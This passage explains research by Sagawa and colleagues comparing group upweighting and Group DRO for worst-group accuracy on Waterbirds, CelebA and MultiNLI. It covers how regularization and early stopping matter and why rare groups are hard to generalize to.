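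Upweighting failed on MultiNLI, where it slightly worsened both average and worst-group performance. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that it emphasized the rare group too much at the expense of the others. They also show that, for losses like those of neural networks, fixed group weights may be unable to produce the best result for the worst group. Suppose that a network can have either a loss of 0.6 on each of two groups, or a loss of 0 on either group and 1 on the other. For any group weights that sum to 1, one of the lopsided solutions has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, so minimizing the weighted loss never produces the balanced solution. Group DRO does produce it, because it minimizes the worst group's loss, which is 0.6 in the balanced solution and 1 in the lopsided ones.

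In networks with standard settings, Group DRO itself did little on CelebA and MultiNLI. Accuracy on new examples from the worst group was only 41% and 66%, about the same as with ordinary training. On Waterbirds, it rose from 60% to 77%. The networks fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group, whichever objective they used. When the training loss is close to zero in every group, changing the group weights has almost no effect.

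The large gains came when the researchers kept the networks from fitting everything, either by strongly penalizing large weights or by stopping training early. On Waterbirds, a strong penalty lowered worst-group accuracy under ordinary training to 36% on training images and 21% on new ones. Group DRO with the same penalty reached 97.5% and 84.6%. When a network can't fit every group, how much weight the loss gives each group therefore determines which ones it fits poorly. When it can fit every group, the harder problem is generalizing from a few examples of a rare group to new ones.

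The four responses suggest why a network can fit all 56 training images of water birds on land but misclassify many new ones. It has probably memorized a dedicated response to each training image and uses a default response, based on the background, for the rest. It hasn't learned a general way to recognize water birds. A strong penalty may keep the network from memorizing individual images, so that it has to rely more on features of the bird.

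These groups made up about 1% of the data, and the researchers had to know which group each training example belonged to. The family of disturbances with a frequency of one in 10 million is much rarer, and would need 100,000 times its normal weight to make up about 1% of the loss. Even then, the extra weight would apply only to the roughly 95,000 variants that appeared in training. The other 905,000 have no training examples, so the network could handle them only if the extra weight led it to learn a rule that covers them too.
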